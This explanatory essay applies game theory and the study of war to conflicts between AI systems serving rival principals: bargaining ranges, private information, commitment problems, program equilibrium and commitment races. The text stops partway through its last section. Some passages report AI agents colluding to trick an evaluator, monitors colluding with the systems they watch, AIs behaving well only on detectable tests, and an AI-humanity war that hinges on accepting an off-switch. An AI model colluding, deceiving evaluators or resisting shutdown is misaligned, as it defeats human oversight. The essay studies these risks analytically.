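# Conflicts between AI systems that no choice of values prevents, and what does prevent them

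## What does it mean for a conflict to survive any choice of values?

Two AI systems that act for different people or organisations can fight, carry out threats or fail to reach a deal, with a result that both sides would have given something up to avoid. Bad values can cause this, but a smaller literature, which borrows from game theory and the study of war, deals with conflicts that happen even when each AI wants what its makers intended and pursues it competently. AI systems acting for different parties will meet more often as firms and governments hand work to AI agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes uses that already range from trading million-dollar assets to recommending actions to commanders in battle.

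Suppose a bankrupt company leaves behind a data centre with 100 racks of processors and no clear owner. A hospital network's AI wants the racks to design drugs, and a flood-warning agency's AI wants them for forecasts. Each AI can break into the centre and try to lock the other out. If both try, the struggle ruins 40 racks, and each has an even chance of ending up with the 60 that still work. They could have taken 50 each, but they fight and destroy 40 racks that either could have used.

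The hospital network and the agency are the *principals*, the organisations on whose behalf the AIs act. An AI's *value target* is whatever its makers intend it to care about, such as its user's wishes, human values on reflection, or a written set of principles. Both AIs in the story also have *intent alignment*, which Christiano (2018) defines in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* as "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." That definition covers only the AI and its operator, not anyone else who wants the racks.

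Five more terms are important from here on. *Utility* is a number that ranks outcomes, and gambles over outcomes, by how much an agent prefers them. An agent that cares only about flood victims has utilities, just as a miser does. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. The *disagreement point* is what each party gets if they reach no agreement, which for the two AIs is a coin flip for 60 racks. A *commitment* binds an agent's own future actions, and it is credible if others can check it and rely on it. A *costly conflict* is an outcome that every party likes less than some other outcome they could have reached. Clifton uses the phrase this way in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*

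Costly conflict in this sense need not involve violence. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine three competing reservation AIs in San Francisco that make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Every system performs flawlessly against its objective, yet prices surge and hundreds of people cannot dine while tables stand empty.

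### Two small games

Game theorists usually predict play with the *Nash equilibrium*, a choice of strategy for each player such that nobody can do better by changing only their own. An equilibrium need not be good for the players, and the standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each cell below, A's utility comes first and B's second.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
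| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So A defects either way, and B does too for the same reason. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and it gives them 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) proved in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* that principals who hand all their decisions to agents can lose almost everything there is to lose in the game's only equilibrium, even when each agent shares its principal's preferences exactly and always plays its best response. For example, suppose the payoffs above were 100 each for mutual cooperation, 101 for a lone defector, −1 for a lone cooperator and 0 each for mutual defection. Utilities would then span 102 points, and each principal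 would get 100 points less in equilibrium than under mutual cooperation. The proof shows that such games exist, but not how often real interactions resemble them. In the randomly generated games that Sourbut and colleagues simulated, better alignment between agent and principal did raise the principals' welfare on average.

Chicken has a different shape. Two drivers head for each other, and each would like the other to swerve.

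| Chicken | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A drives on** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

This game has two equilibria without a crash, one in which A swerves and one in which B does, and the players disagree about which is better. (In a third equilibrium, each drives on one time in ten, so they crash one time in a hundred.) A crash happens when each expects the other to give way. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, unless the other driver has just done the same. The temptation to commit first leads to what later writers call a commitment race.

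### What a fight is worth

Neither table allows any haggling, and real disputants can usually talk. The political scientist James Fearon put talking back in. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two parties bargaining over $100. They keep whatever split they agree on. Either can instead start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of the whole sum. War is therefore worth

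0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 − 20 = 30

to each of them. Any split that gives both sides more than 30 beats fighting for both, so the *bargaining range* runs from 30/70 to 70/30, and at the very ends one side is merely indifferent. The data centre gives the same figure by another route, since half a chance of 60 racks is also worth 30.

In general, set the value of the prize at 1, let A win with probability *p*, and let the war cost A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*. War is worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. A deal that gives A the share *x* is better for both whenever

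*p* − *a* < *x* < *p* + *b*.

The width of that range is *a* + *b*, the total cost of fighting. A change in military strength shifts the range but doesn't change its width. If A would win four times in five and the costs are still 20 each, the acceptable deals run from 60/40 to 100/0, a range as wide as before.

The result depends on three assumptions. First, there is one true probability that A would win, and both sides know it exists, even if their estimates differ. Second, neither side likes gambling for its own sake. Third, the prize is divisible. Fearon thinks the third assumption is less restrictive than it looks, because parties can make side payments or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did to allocate construction contracts without a war.

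If the hospital's AI cared about malaria drugs instead of cancer drugs, or if a speculator who planned to rent out the racks replaced the hospital, the odds would still be even and the fight would still ruin 40 racks. If each additional rack matters as much as the last, a fight is still worth the same to each side as 30 racks for certain. If each additional rack matters less than the last, a sure share is even more attractive compared with a gamble, so the range of splits that both sides prefer to fighting widens.

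Values can move the ends of the range when the costs fall outside the prize, as in the $100 example. Fearon points out that his cost terms measure the damage of war relative to what a side stands to gain. Suppose A comes to care five times as much about the prize but no more about its losses. Its cost shrinks from 20 to 4 on the prize's scale, so war is now worth 46 to it, and the range narrows to the splits between 46/54 and 70/30 but doesn't close. To close it, A would have to enjoy the war itself enough to outweigh B's costs. Clifton allows that a purely spiteful agent, or one that would rather punish forever than settle for less, could be like this, but considers such extremes quite unlikely.

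So under nearly any values, there is a deal both AIs prefer to war, but they still disagree about the terms. Inside the range, every dollar for A is a dollar less for B. Both prefer either a 35/65 or a 65/35 split to war, but they disagree about which split is better. This is a *bargaining problem*, in which the parties prefer any of several agreements to none but rank those agreements differently. Making either AI kinder to its own principal, or wiser about that principal's deeper wishes, does nothing to settle the disagreement.

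### The puzzle and where it came from

Fearon argues that if rational agents fight when both know that fighting destroys 40 out of 100, an explanation has to identify what kept them from a settlement they both preferred. Showing that war looked attractive to each side is not enough. The explanations he finds most convincing are that each side has private information it has reason to misrepresent, and that the sides cannot make binding promises. Clifton adds a third, that both sides have committed to demands that cannot both be met.

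Thomas Schelling laid the groundwork in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which treats most conflicts as bargaining and shows how a party can gain by limiting its own options. Fearon then posed the question precisely for states in his article. Jesse Clifton did the most to extend it to AI, in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which is a research group concerned with preventing suffering on a vast scale. The agenda combined international relations and game theory with machine learning and decision theory. Around the same time, other researchers founded the field of cooperative AI, which aims to make AI systems better at finding joint gains.

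Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, compares aligned AIs to the American and Soviet governments during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Both governments were aligned with human values in a loose sense, since both would have regarded total nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, yet they came close to fighting one. An AI might bargain far better than Kennedy and Khrushchev did, which could weaken the analogy. Torges replies that bargaining skill would not have guaranteed a settlement, because two very clever parties can still have incompatible ideas of which settlements are acceptable.

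### The claim, stated exactly

The claim at issue concerns a single developer with a single lever:

A developer can choose the values one AI is meant to pursue, but not the aims of other agents, which differ from that AI's. No choice of values is therefore enough by itself to guarantee that the AI avoids harmful conflict, even if the AI pursues those values faithfully.

The claim is only that no choice of values guarantees the absence of conflict. A value target can still remove a particular conflict, since an AI with no use for processors won't fight over a data centre. The claim also doesn't imply that conflict is likely or that all values are equally dangerous. Clifton describes a spectrum of conflict-prone preferences, including mild spite and a taste for risk, which shrink the set of deals an agent prefers to fighting and so make every other cause of conflict worse. A fair objection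 is that some cleverly chosen target, such as one that includes concern for rivals, might be an exception, and answering it requires a separate argument.

Conflict would not persist, at least in any interesting sense, if every agent had the same values, although people sometimes take the claim that conflict survives any choice of values to mean that it would. This depends on what "the same" means. Two AIs with the identical instruction "get the racks for your principal" have symmetric values but opposed interests. Hammond and colleagues' criterion is identical preferences over outcomes, as when teammates win a prize together or not at all. If both AIs wanted the racks to go wherever they would save the most lives, they might disagree about the facts, but neither would gain by bluffing or threatening the other.

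AI systems that want the same thing could still get in each other's way. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, one on American rules for letting emergency vehicles pass and one on Indian rules, which have drivers pull over to the opposite side. The mixed pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the fine-tuning. By the bare definition, this is also costly conflict, since everyone wanted the ambulance to get through. But agents with identical preferences can easily avoid it if they can talk. One announces what it will do and the rest follow, because none of them has a reason to lie or deviate.

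Agents can end up with a bad outcome even when their values are nearly identical. Vincent Conitzer's talk *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023) presents a game between two AIs whose designers have aligned them closely to the same objective, with slight differences. Some outcomes are excellent for everyone, but the only equilibrium is the worst outcome in the game. Sourbut and colleagues prove a general version, in which the agents' preferences can be arbitrarily close and the loss in the only equilibrium approaches the maximum as the number of available actions grows. These games are constructed, and in many ordinary games small differences in values do less harm, but they show that bringing everyone's values 99% of the way to agreement need not remove 99% of the danger.

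### Two kinds of remedy

A *value-based remedy* changes what an AI or its principal ultimately wants. One example is training spite out of a system. Clifton suggests doing this by avoiding training environments that reward an agent for beating its opponents' scores, since those give it a reason to hurt others at its own expense. A *structural remedy* changes the principals' commitments, their information, the form of the interaction or its enforcement, without changing what the principals ultimately want.

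In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either a change in the players' values or a fine can produce cooperation. If each player cares about the other's payoff as much as their own, each adds the two payoffs together. Against a cooperator, cooperation is then worth 6 and defection 5. Against a defector, cooperation is worth 5 and defection 2. Both players therefore cooperate, but changing their values requires access to both of them. Alternatively, a court could leave their values alone and fine any defector 3 points. Defection would then yield 2 instead of 5 against a cooperator, where cooperation yields 3, and −2 instead of 1 against a defector, where cooperation yields 0. Two entirely selfish players would therefore cooperate as well. The court doesn't need access to anyone's values, but it must be able to observe what the players did and collect the fine.

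Some proposals blur the boundary by giving an AI an additional goal as a decoy for threats. They count as structural here because they change the AI's motivation but not its principal's wishes. The distinction is useful because it raises the question of whose AI a remedy would have to change. Hammond and colleagues warn that an intervention that depends on modifying the agents' objectives is unlikely to help when private, self-interested actors develop those agents independently. The hospital network can retrain its own AI but not the flood agency's, though it can offer to show its plans to the flood agency's AI or to sign an agreement.

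## Which conflicts would openness and binding promises prevent?

Fearon explains war mainly by private information and the inability to make binding promises. He also considers a prize that nobody can divide, but finds this explanation less convincing. He rejects several popular explanations, including anarchy, the lack of a world government to punish aggressors. Anarchy leaves states free to attack, but it doesn't explain why two states would fight when they could agree on the war's likely result and avoid the destruction. He makes the same objection to the idea that states fight because a rival is growing stronger, since the rival could offer concessions.

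Clifton carries this list over to AI. The incompatible demands in Clifton's version are one case of miscoordination, in which a peaceful outcome is open to both parties but their separate choices miss it. Clifton argues informally that these four causes are the only ones for agents that maximise expected utility, apart from a few odd cases. In one of them, an agent refuses to cooperate because it suspects the other side of punishing cooperators. (Agents that like hurting each other fall outside the list, because a fight may not be costly to them.)

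Three of the four causes each have a direct remedy, which is to show the other side what you know, to bind yourself to a deal, or to draw lots and bind yourself to the result, but the fourth, miscoordination, is harder to remedy.

### Secrets worth lying about

In the earlier dispute over $100, each side has an even chance of winning and war costs A $20, so war is worth $30 to A. This time A doesn't know how much war would cost B. It would cost a tough B almost nothing and a weak B $40, so war is worth $50 to a tough B and $10 to a weak one. A thinks the two types are equally likely and can make a single demand, which B either accepts or answers with war.

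If A demands 50, even a tough B accepts (assume that a side with nothing to gain from fighting gives in), and A has 50 for certain. If A demands 90, a weak B accepts the remaining 10 and a tough B fights. A can then expect

0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 30 = 60.

Demanding between 50 and 90 is worse for A than demanding 90, because a tough B would refuse either demand and a weak B would accept either. So A demands 90 and accepts a 50% chance of a war that destroys 20. A would make the same demand whenever it believed the chance that B is weak was above one in three.

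A has made no mistake here, and B can't convince A that it is tough just by saying so, because a weak B would say the same thing to get 50 instead of 10. Sometimes the stronger side doesn't even try to correct the other side's false belief. In his notes on the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5, Fearon quotes a historian who thinks many Russians held Japan's army in contempt, perhaps because that army deliberately concealed its strength.

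Often no negotiating procedure, however clever, can solve this problem, as the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983. In their setting, a seller and a buyer each know only what an object is worth to themselves, and neither can be sure that the buyer values it more. If both take part voluntarily, each reports whatever serves it best and no outsider subsidises the deal, no procedure can guarantee that a sale happens exactly when the buyer values the object more.

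The $100 dispute has a similar difficulty. If B's claims can't be checked, any arrangement that always prevents a fight has to give a tough B and a weak B the same share, because otherwise whichever type got less would pose as the other. That share must be at least $50, or a tough B would fight. This leaves A with at most $50, which is less than the $60 it can expect by gambling.

The difficulty disappears if B can prove to A whether it is tough or weak, and they agree in advance that a tough B will get 60 and a weak B 15. A then expects 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 85 = 62.5, more than the 60 it expects from gambling. A tough B gets 60 instead of 50, and a weak B gets 15 instead of 10. Everyone gains because they no longer risk destroying 20.

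Parties will often reveal how tough they are if they can prove it. The toughest do so first, which makes anyone who stays silent look weaker. The next toughest then have a reason to prove their toughness too, and so on, until staying silent reveals weakness. Economists call this *unravelling*. Di Giovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, list the ways it can fail. Disclosure may take too many resources, the other side may not know whether a silent party was able to disclose anything, or the proof may expose something else that its owner needs to hide.

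### Promises that nobody can make

Now suppose neither side has secrets. A would win a war today with probability 0.7, but B is growing, and by next year A's chance will have fallen to 0.3. War costs each side $10, and only who ends up with the $100 after next year matters. War today is worth 0.7 × $100 − $10 = $60 to A and 0.3 × $100 − $10 = $20 to B. A 70/30 split would give each side $10 more than war would.

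A rejects the split because it won't last. Next year war will be worth 60 to B, so B will fight rather than let A keep more than 40. A can get at most 40 by waiting, while war today is worth 60 to A. So A attacks now, and the two sides lose 20 between them.

Openness would not prevent these conflicts. If A could read B's mind, A would only confirm that B means to reopen the deal. A binding promise would work, and B would be glad to make one, since 30 is better than the 20 it can expect from war. Clifton mentions that B could commit to staying no stronger than it is, or to compensating A for its weaker position. B could also pay in advance. If A expects to keep 40 next year, a payment of a little over 20 today makes peace better than war for A and still leaves B much better off than war would. But B must be unable to take the payment back once it is strong, and it may have nothing suitable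 to give. Fearon concludes that wars against a rising rival come from this inability to make binding promises, rather than from the rival's growth itself.

### Prizes that nobody can divide

Clifton's example of an indivisible prize is a holy site that two countries both claim. Suppose the site is worth 100 to each country, each is equally likely to win a war, and each would lose 20 by fighting. War is then worth 30 to each country and a coin toss is worth 50, so both should prefer the toss. But after the toss, the loser has nothing and war is still worth 30 to it, so it fights. Both countries can foresee this, so the toss doesn't settle the dispute.

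The toss would have worked if both had bound themselves to honour the result. Powell (2006) therefore argues that indivisible prizes should count as commitment problems, not as a separate cause of war. Clifton's full list still has a separate entry for parties that cannot randomise. AI systems should seldom be in that position because, as Di Giovanni and Clifton note, they can agree to act on the same natural source of randomness without trusting anyone to toss the coin.

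### A war between AI and humanity

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, applies these causes to AI in the most detail. Goldstein assumes AI systems that have roughly human-level power, can plan strategically and have goals that conflict with ours. His AIs are therefore misaligned, unlike the hospital's and the flood agency's. But the mechanisms work the same way whatever the parties care about, and several of his points would apply to two well-aligned AIs that serve rival firms.

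Goldstein argues that humans and AIs would find it unusually hard to agree on who would win a war between them, because test scores don't translate into a chance of victory, there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from, and nobody can tell what an AI plans by examining its internal workings. Suppose the prize is worth 100, war would destroy a fifth of it, and each side puts its own chance of winning at 80%. Each side then expects 64 from war, and no peaceful split of the 100 can give both that much.

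Uncertainty alone doesn't make two parties disagree, since both might give each side a 50% chance of winning. Goldstein accepts this point and gives two reasons to expect disagreement: AIs and humans may analyse evidence differently, and many humans may refuse to believe that an AI could beat them. The first reason matters more for rational parties. Fearon cites a result by the game theorist Robert Aumann that two rational agents can't hold different estimates of the same event if their rationality and their disagreement are common knowledge, meaning that each knows of them, knows that the other knows, and so on. That result requires the agents to start from the same prior beliefs, which a human and an AI might not do.

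Goldstein's argument about commitment is stronger, because it requires only that people expect AI to keep improving. If humanity expects AI systems to be much more powerful in a few years, it is in A's position in the example above and can't rely on a bargain that the AIs could later reopen. Goldstein adds that sudden jumps in ability are more dangerous than steady growth, because steady growth lets the weakening side keep adjusting the terms a little at a time.

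Some bargains would themselves shift power between humans and AIs. If an AI agreed to let humans install an off-switch, it would be weaker in every later dispute and would have to trust humans not to exploit the concession. If humans granted AIs a right to improve themselves, humans would be the weaker party and would have to trust the AIs. A compromise that allowed only limited self-improvement would reduce this shift in power but not eliminate it.

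Goldstein's third cause is a shortage of *focal points*, the obvious stopping places, such as a coastline or a ban on nuclear weapons, that help enemies keep a war limited. AIs may have no cities or civilians that we could spare in return for their sparing ours. Goldstein classes this as a commitment problem, but in Clifton's terms it is a coordination problem, because limited war is an equilibrium in Goldstein's game and each side would keep to it if it expected the other to. Goldstein's proposed remedies include better measurement of AI capabilities, a cap on how fast they grow and a place for AI systems in democratic institutions. The cap directly targets the shift in power, but it requires someone able to enforce it.

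### Programs that read each other

States can rarely open their minds to inspection or make a promise unbreakable. Software might manage both. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz worked out a simple case in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). In a *program game*, each player submits a program to act for it, and each program can read the others' code before it chooses. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma from earlier, with 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one defects. Both players submit this program:

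*If the other program's code is the same as mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

The two copies match, so they cooperate and each player gets 3. If A submits anything else, B's program detects a mismatch and defects, which leaves A with 1 at most. Neither player can gain by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. The players are as selfish as before, but A can no longer change its move without changing what B's program reads.

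This program is brittle, because one extra space in the code is enough to turn two cooperators into defectors. A sturdier program, which Critch, Dennis and Russell analysed in 2022, looks for a mathematical proof, up to some fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the rules of proof are sound, no other program can exploit it. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, explain why two copies of it cooperate even though each one's choice depends on the other's. They use Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true", it can prove S. Let S be "both copies cooperate". If there were a short enough proof of S, both copies would find it and cooperate, which would make S true. The system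 can prove this conditional, so it can also prove S. The copies then find the proof and cooperate, provided that the length limit is large enough.

A program can also simulate its opponent instead of proving things about it. Caspar Oesterheld's version (2019) cooperates with a small probability, say 5%. The rest of the time it runs the other program against itself and copies what that program does. When two copies meet, the 5% chance of cooperating keeps them from simulating each other forever. The chain ends after 20 levels on average, when the innermost copy cooperates, and every copy above it then does the same. The drawback is that 5% of the time the program cooperates even with an opponent that always defects.

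*A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet, 2010) shows that conditional commitments can make any outcome an equilibrium if it gives each player more than that player could secure for itself when the others tried to hurt it as much as possible. Each player commits to doing its part if the others have made matching commitments, and to punishing them if they haven't. Game theorists use the name "folk theorem" for a result that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria.

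In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a player can always secure 1 by defecting. Mutual cooperation therefore qualifies, but so does a coin toss between mutual cooperation and letting A defect alone, which is worth 4 to A and 1.5 to B on average. The theorem assumes that everyone knows everyone's payoffs, that each player can read the others' commitments and can't break its own, and that all of them see the same coin toss. Under those assumptions, the war against a rising rival and the fight over the holy site need not happen. The theorem doesn't cover the gamble against a B of unknown toughness, because there A doesn't know B's payoffs.

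### Disclosure with conditions attached

Di Giovanni and Clifton extend the theorem to parties with secrets. Their leading example is a country that could prevent a war by proving that its army is strong, but only by letting in inspectors, who would also learn where its defences have a weak point. The rival knows the weak point is in one of two places. It would lose more from a sneak attack on the wrong place than it would gain from one on the right place, so it won't try one unless an inspection reveals which is which. The strong country therefore keeps the inspectors out. If the rival then thinks the country is probably weak, it demands too much and the two go to war.

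Di Giovanni and Clifton propose a commitment that covers disclosure as well as action: *I will reveal my secrets to you and keep to the agreed plan if your commitment does the same. Otherwise I will reveal nothing and punish you.* The rival learns where the weak point is only if it has already bound itself to a plan that rules out attacking it. They prove that such commitments can support, as an equilibrium, any efficient outcome that gives each party at least what it could get, knowing its own secret, if the others punished it. This gets around the obstacle Myerson and Satterthwaite found, because a party that has to prove its claims can't profit by lying.

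The proof assumes that each party can prove its exact situation, and that parties may stay silent but can't fake evidence. Before any party learns its own situation, they all share the same beliefs about how likely each situation is. The proof also assumes that their commitments are readable and binding, and that they can act on a common random signal. Di Giovanni and Clifton say that neither human institutions nor AI systems meet these conditions today, and they present them as a target for research.

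They also suggest how AI systems might meet it. If an AI simply hands over its source code, the other side can't be sure that this is the code in charge, and the code may reveal the secrets. So each AI could place a copy of itself in a sealed computing environment, where the copies can inspect each other completely but can't act on the outside world. The copies report back only what the commitments permit. If one tries to send out something that another party's commitment withholds, the environment erases everything. No mediator has to judge anyone's case, but both sides still have to trust the environment.

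### Experiments with open strategies

Language models can already read strategic code fairly well. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the programs' telltale names and 84% when they scrambled every label in the code. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores are a lower bound. Still, misreading one program in eight would be dangerous for an agent that relies on its reading of an opponent's code to decide whether to go to war.

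Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents built on Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, write programs to play against each other. The researchers instructed some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceit, and some to deceive where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times, with ten rounds of rewriting per run, and each agent could study its opponent's previous program before writing its next one. The deceivers did not do much better than their opponents, and the honest agents lost only moderately to the others.

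Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated evolution, letting the more successful types spread. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, populations settled on either the honest or the deceptive type. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's, the plain payoff maximisers took over completely. These results are weak evidence that openness produces cooperation. The programs relied on reading their opponent's code most in the first round and much less afterwards, when they turned to simple rules based on the history of play. Repetition can sustain that kind of cooperation even when players can't see each other's code.

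Glass (2026) studied a game without repeated play in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*. Each player's strategy is a short text in plain English that everyone can read. One player, the dictator, either shares 60 units equally with the other or takes them all. A language model reads both texts and decides which choice the dictator's text implies. Glass entered nine strategies and had each play dictator to all nine, including itself, for a total of 81 decisions. Two other leading models judged the same cases and agreed with the first on 78 and 79 of them.

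For six of the nine strategies, some other entry did at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. Those six included both "always share" and "always take", which finished last. The other three all shared only under certain conditions, and the highest-scoring strategy shares with exactly those players who would share with it. The ranking depends on which nine strategies Glass chose to enter. It also depends on the assumption that each extra unit is worth less than the one before, so a player gained about five times as much from being shared with as it lost by sharing. The players couldn't cheat, because the judge carried out whatever each text said.

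Two of the three survivors would still have fought each other. One takes from players who are generous to everybody, on the grounds that their generosity helps exploiters survive. The other takes from anyone who takes from those generous players. They agree that exploiters deserve punishment and cooperators deserve a share, but each violates the other's code. Glass calculates that a population would do almost equally well under either code, so the two are fighting over very little. Perfect openness doesn't prevent the fight, because each can read the other's full text and finds the violation there.

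Real agents will usually have only partial information about each other. Duclaux and colleagues studied this case with eight programs playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program receives a set of probabilities for which of the eight it is facing, and cooperates if the total probability of the programs it would cooperate with is high enough. *Transparency* here is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes. When programs required a probability of 80%, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population evolved towards it. The transparency needed for cooperation was no higher than 0.14 when programs required a probability of only 50%, and cooperation needed full transparency when they required certainty.

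In this model, a little more openness can have no effect or change the outcome completely, depending on where the threshold lies. The exact figures apply only to these eight programs, but a theorem in the same work is more general. If each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but acts differently, the only outcomes that are stable when nobody randomises are those of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Information about an agent therefore helps only if it is tied to what the agent will actually do. For example, an AI that can tell a test from a real interaction could behave well on every test its counterpart can run and still act differently afterwards.

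Duclaux and colleagues worry that cooperation could undermine safety schemes in which AI systems check one another's work. In these schemes, the two "prisoners" are a monitor and the system it watches, and cooperation between them is collusion against the humans who rely on the monitor. They cite a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents worked together to trick an evaluator, with some ending their own runs to get information for the others. Their experiment found that transparency makes cooperation easier, but it contains no separate finding about collusion. Whether easier cooperation is welcome depends on who is cooperating and against whom. A developer that makes its AIs transparent to a rival's AIs to prevent wars may also make it easier for the two sides' AIs to conspire.

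### Where the cures run out

Openness and binding promises may come too late to prevent some conflicts. Clifton points out that AI systems may be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can inspect another system's workings or design a successor that others can trust. Until then, they may be little better than humans at solving problems of information and commitment. Competition could prolong this period, because if building a more transparent successor is slow, an AI that does so may fall behind a rival that doesn't. Rival developers could shorten the period by cooperating. Di Giovanni and Clifton doubt that separately trained AIs would understand each other's commitments unless their developers had planned for it.

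Some facts may also take too many resources to verify, even when the parties are willing. Clifton imagines civilisations so complex that the only way to learn how ready they are to fight is to run resource-intensive simulations of them in many situations. A version of this problem arises even with tiny programs. Duclaux and colleagues show that proving that a search for a proof has failed can take longer than the search itself. The outcomes of two pairings among their eight programs depend on an unsolved question about the length of such proofs.

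Perfect commitment and perfect disclosure would remove the first three causes of conflict, but Clifton warns that partial progress toward them isn't always an improvement and could make matters worse. An AI that becomes somewhat better at binding itself may make more threats, because its victims are more likely to believe them. It would then have to carry out the threats that fail.

The last problem, that many different outcomes can be equilibria, would remain even if every assumption held. The folk theorems show that good agreements can be equilibria, but they don't rule out the others. With full transparency, Duclaux and colleagues found equilibria in which their programs always cooperate, equilibria in which they always defect and one in which they cooperate about 61% of the time. Glass's winning strategy is also ambiguous when played against a copy of itself. "I share if you share" is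 consistent with both sharing and with both taking, and the copies share only because the judge reads the text that way. In the $100 dispute, suitable commitments can support every split between 30/70 and 70/30. If A's program accepts no less than $65 and B's accepts no less than $60, the demands total more than $100, and the two sides go to war even though both commitments are genuine, readable and irrevocable.

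## How can binding commitments cause a war that neither side wants?

A competent AI might bind itself to a demand that could clash with a rival's because in bargaining, as in the game of Chicken, the side that binds itself first often gets what it wants.

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. The seller can see this, so she has to take $16,000 or lose the sale.

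Schelling then supposes that the buyer and seller bargain by letter, in a culture where a signed offer is absolutely binding. A letter binds its writer once it is signed, but the other side learns of it only when it arrives. If the buyer signs a letter offering at most $16,000 while the seller's letter insisting on at least $19,000 is in the post, there is no sale, even though both would have gained from a sale at any price in between.

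### The argument for a race

In *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo applies this idea to advanced AI. He considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how they came to face a choice. If such an agent learns that a rival has irrevocably bound itself to fight for 60% of a prize, it can either take 40% or go to war. It takes the 40%, even though the rival created this choice on purpose. It would resist only if giving in might invite more demands later. Kokotajlo thinks this concern for reputation is enough reason to resist in most everyday cases, such as when a child refuses to hand over lunch money, but may not be when the stakes are very high.

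If agents yield to commitments they learn of, an agent gains by committing before the others do. An agent that waits could also gain, by learning more and choosing better commitments. Kokotajlo grants this, but argues that the advantage of being early makes agents commit sooner than would be best for them as a group. They may therefore fix their demands while they know little about game theory or each other. If two agents commit without knowing of each other's commitments, their demands may be incompatible, and neither can give way.

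The argument depends heavily on its first premise, that agents yield. Nobody gains by racing to commit against an agent known never to yield. But a policy of never yielding is itself a commitment, and it can conflict with another agent's commitment.

"First" in this argument refers to what each agent has learned about the other, which need not follow the clock. Suppose A binds itself on Monday and B on Friday. If B has learned nothing about A by Friday, A's commitment can't influence B's, and the two can clash just as if both had acted at the same moment. The order can even run backwards. If A can predict how an AI that nobody has built yet will commit, and adapts to that prediction, the unbuilt AI has in effect gone first. A developer with a two-year lead therefore can't be sure that its AI will win the race. (For the same reason, Kokotajlo counts adopting an "updateless" decision theory,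 under which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning anything, as making many commitments at once.)

Ignorance can be an advantage in bargaining. Schelling points out that bargainers may do better if others know that messages can't reach them, since no message can then deter them from committing. An AI in a race to commit may therefore have a reason to avoid learning about its rivals until it has bound itself, even though it would need that knowledge to avoid a clash.

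### Two demands for 60%

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in its 2026 research agenda. Two AIs can each build a successor that will demand 60% of a disputed resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has built. Both may lock in the demand before either sees that the other has done so.

Suppose the resource is the 100 racks from the data centre, so a fight is worth 30 racks to each side. Suppose also that two flexible AIs would split the racks evenly, and that a flexible AI would accept 40 from one that had locked in a demand for 60. Each cell lists A's racks first.

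| | B stays flexible | B locks in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **A locks in 60** | 60, 40 | 30, 30 |

This is a version of Chicken. If A thinks B has locked in with probability *q*, then locking in is worth 60 − 30*q* to A and staying flexible is worth 50 − 10*q*. Locking in is better whenever *q* is below one half, so A can lock in without being reckless if it thinks B probably hasn't. If both AIs think this, they both lock in and get 30 racks each instead of the 50 they would get by both staying flexible. In the equilibrium where each locks in half the time, they fight one time in four and average 45 racks each.

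Hammond and colleagues note that a commitment may be credible only to the extent that humans cannot intervene, which is a reason to hand decisions about fighting to an AI. Schelling described a human equivalent, an agent whose instructions nobody can change in time. If the hospital network or the flood agency wants a tough bargainer, it may therefore give up the power to stop a fight before it starts.

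### Why a promise to back down may not help

The AIs would avoid the war if both made softer commitments. Each would demand 60 but back down if it verified that the other had made an incompatible demand.

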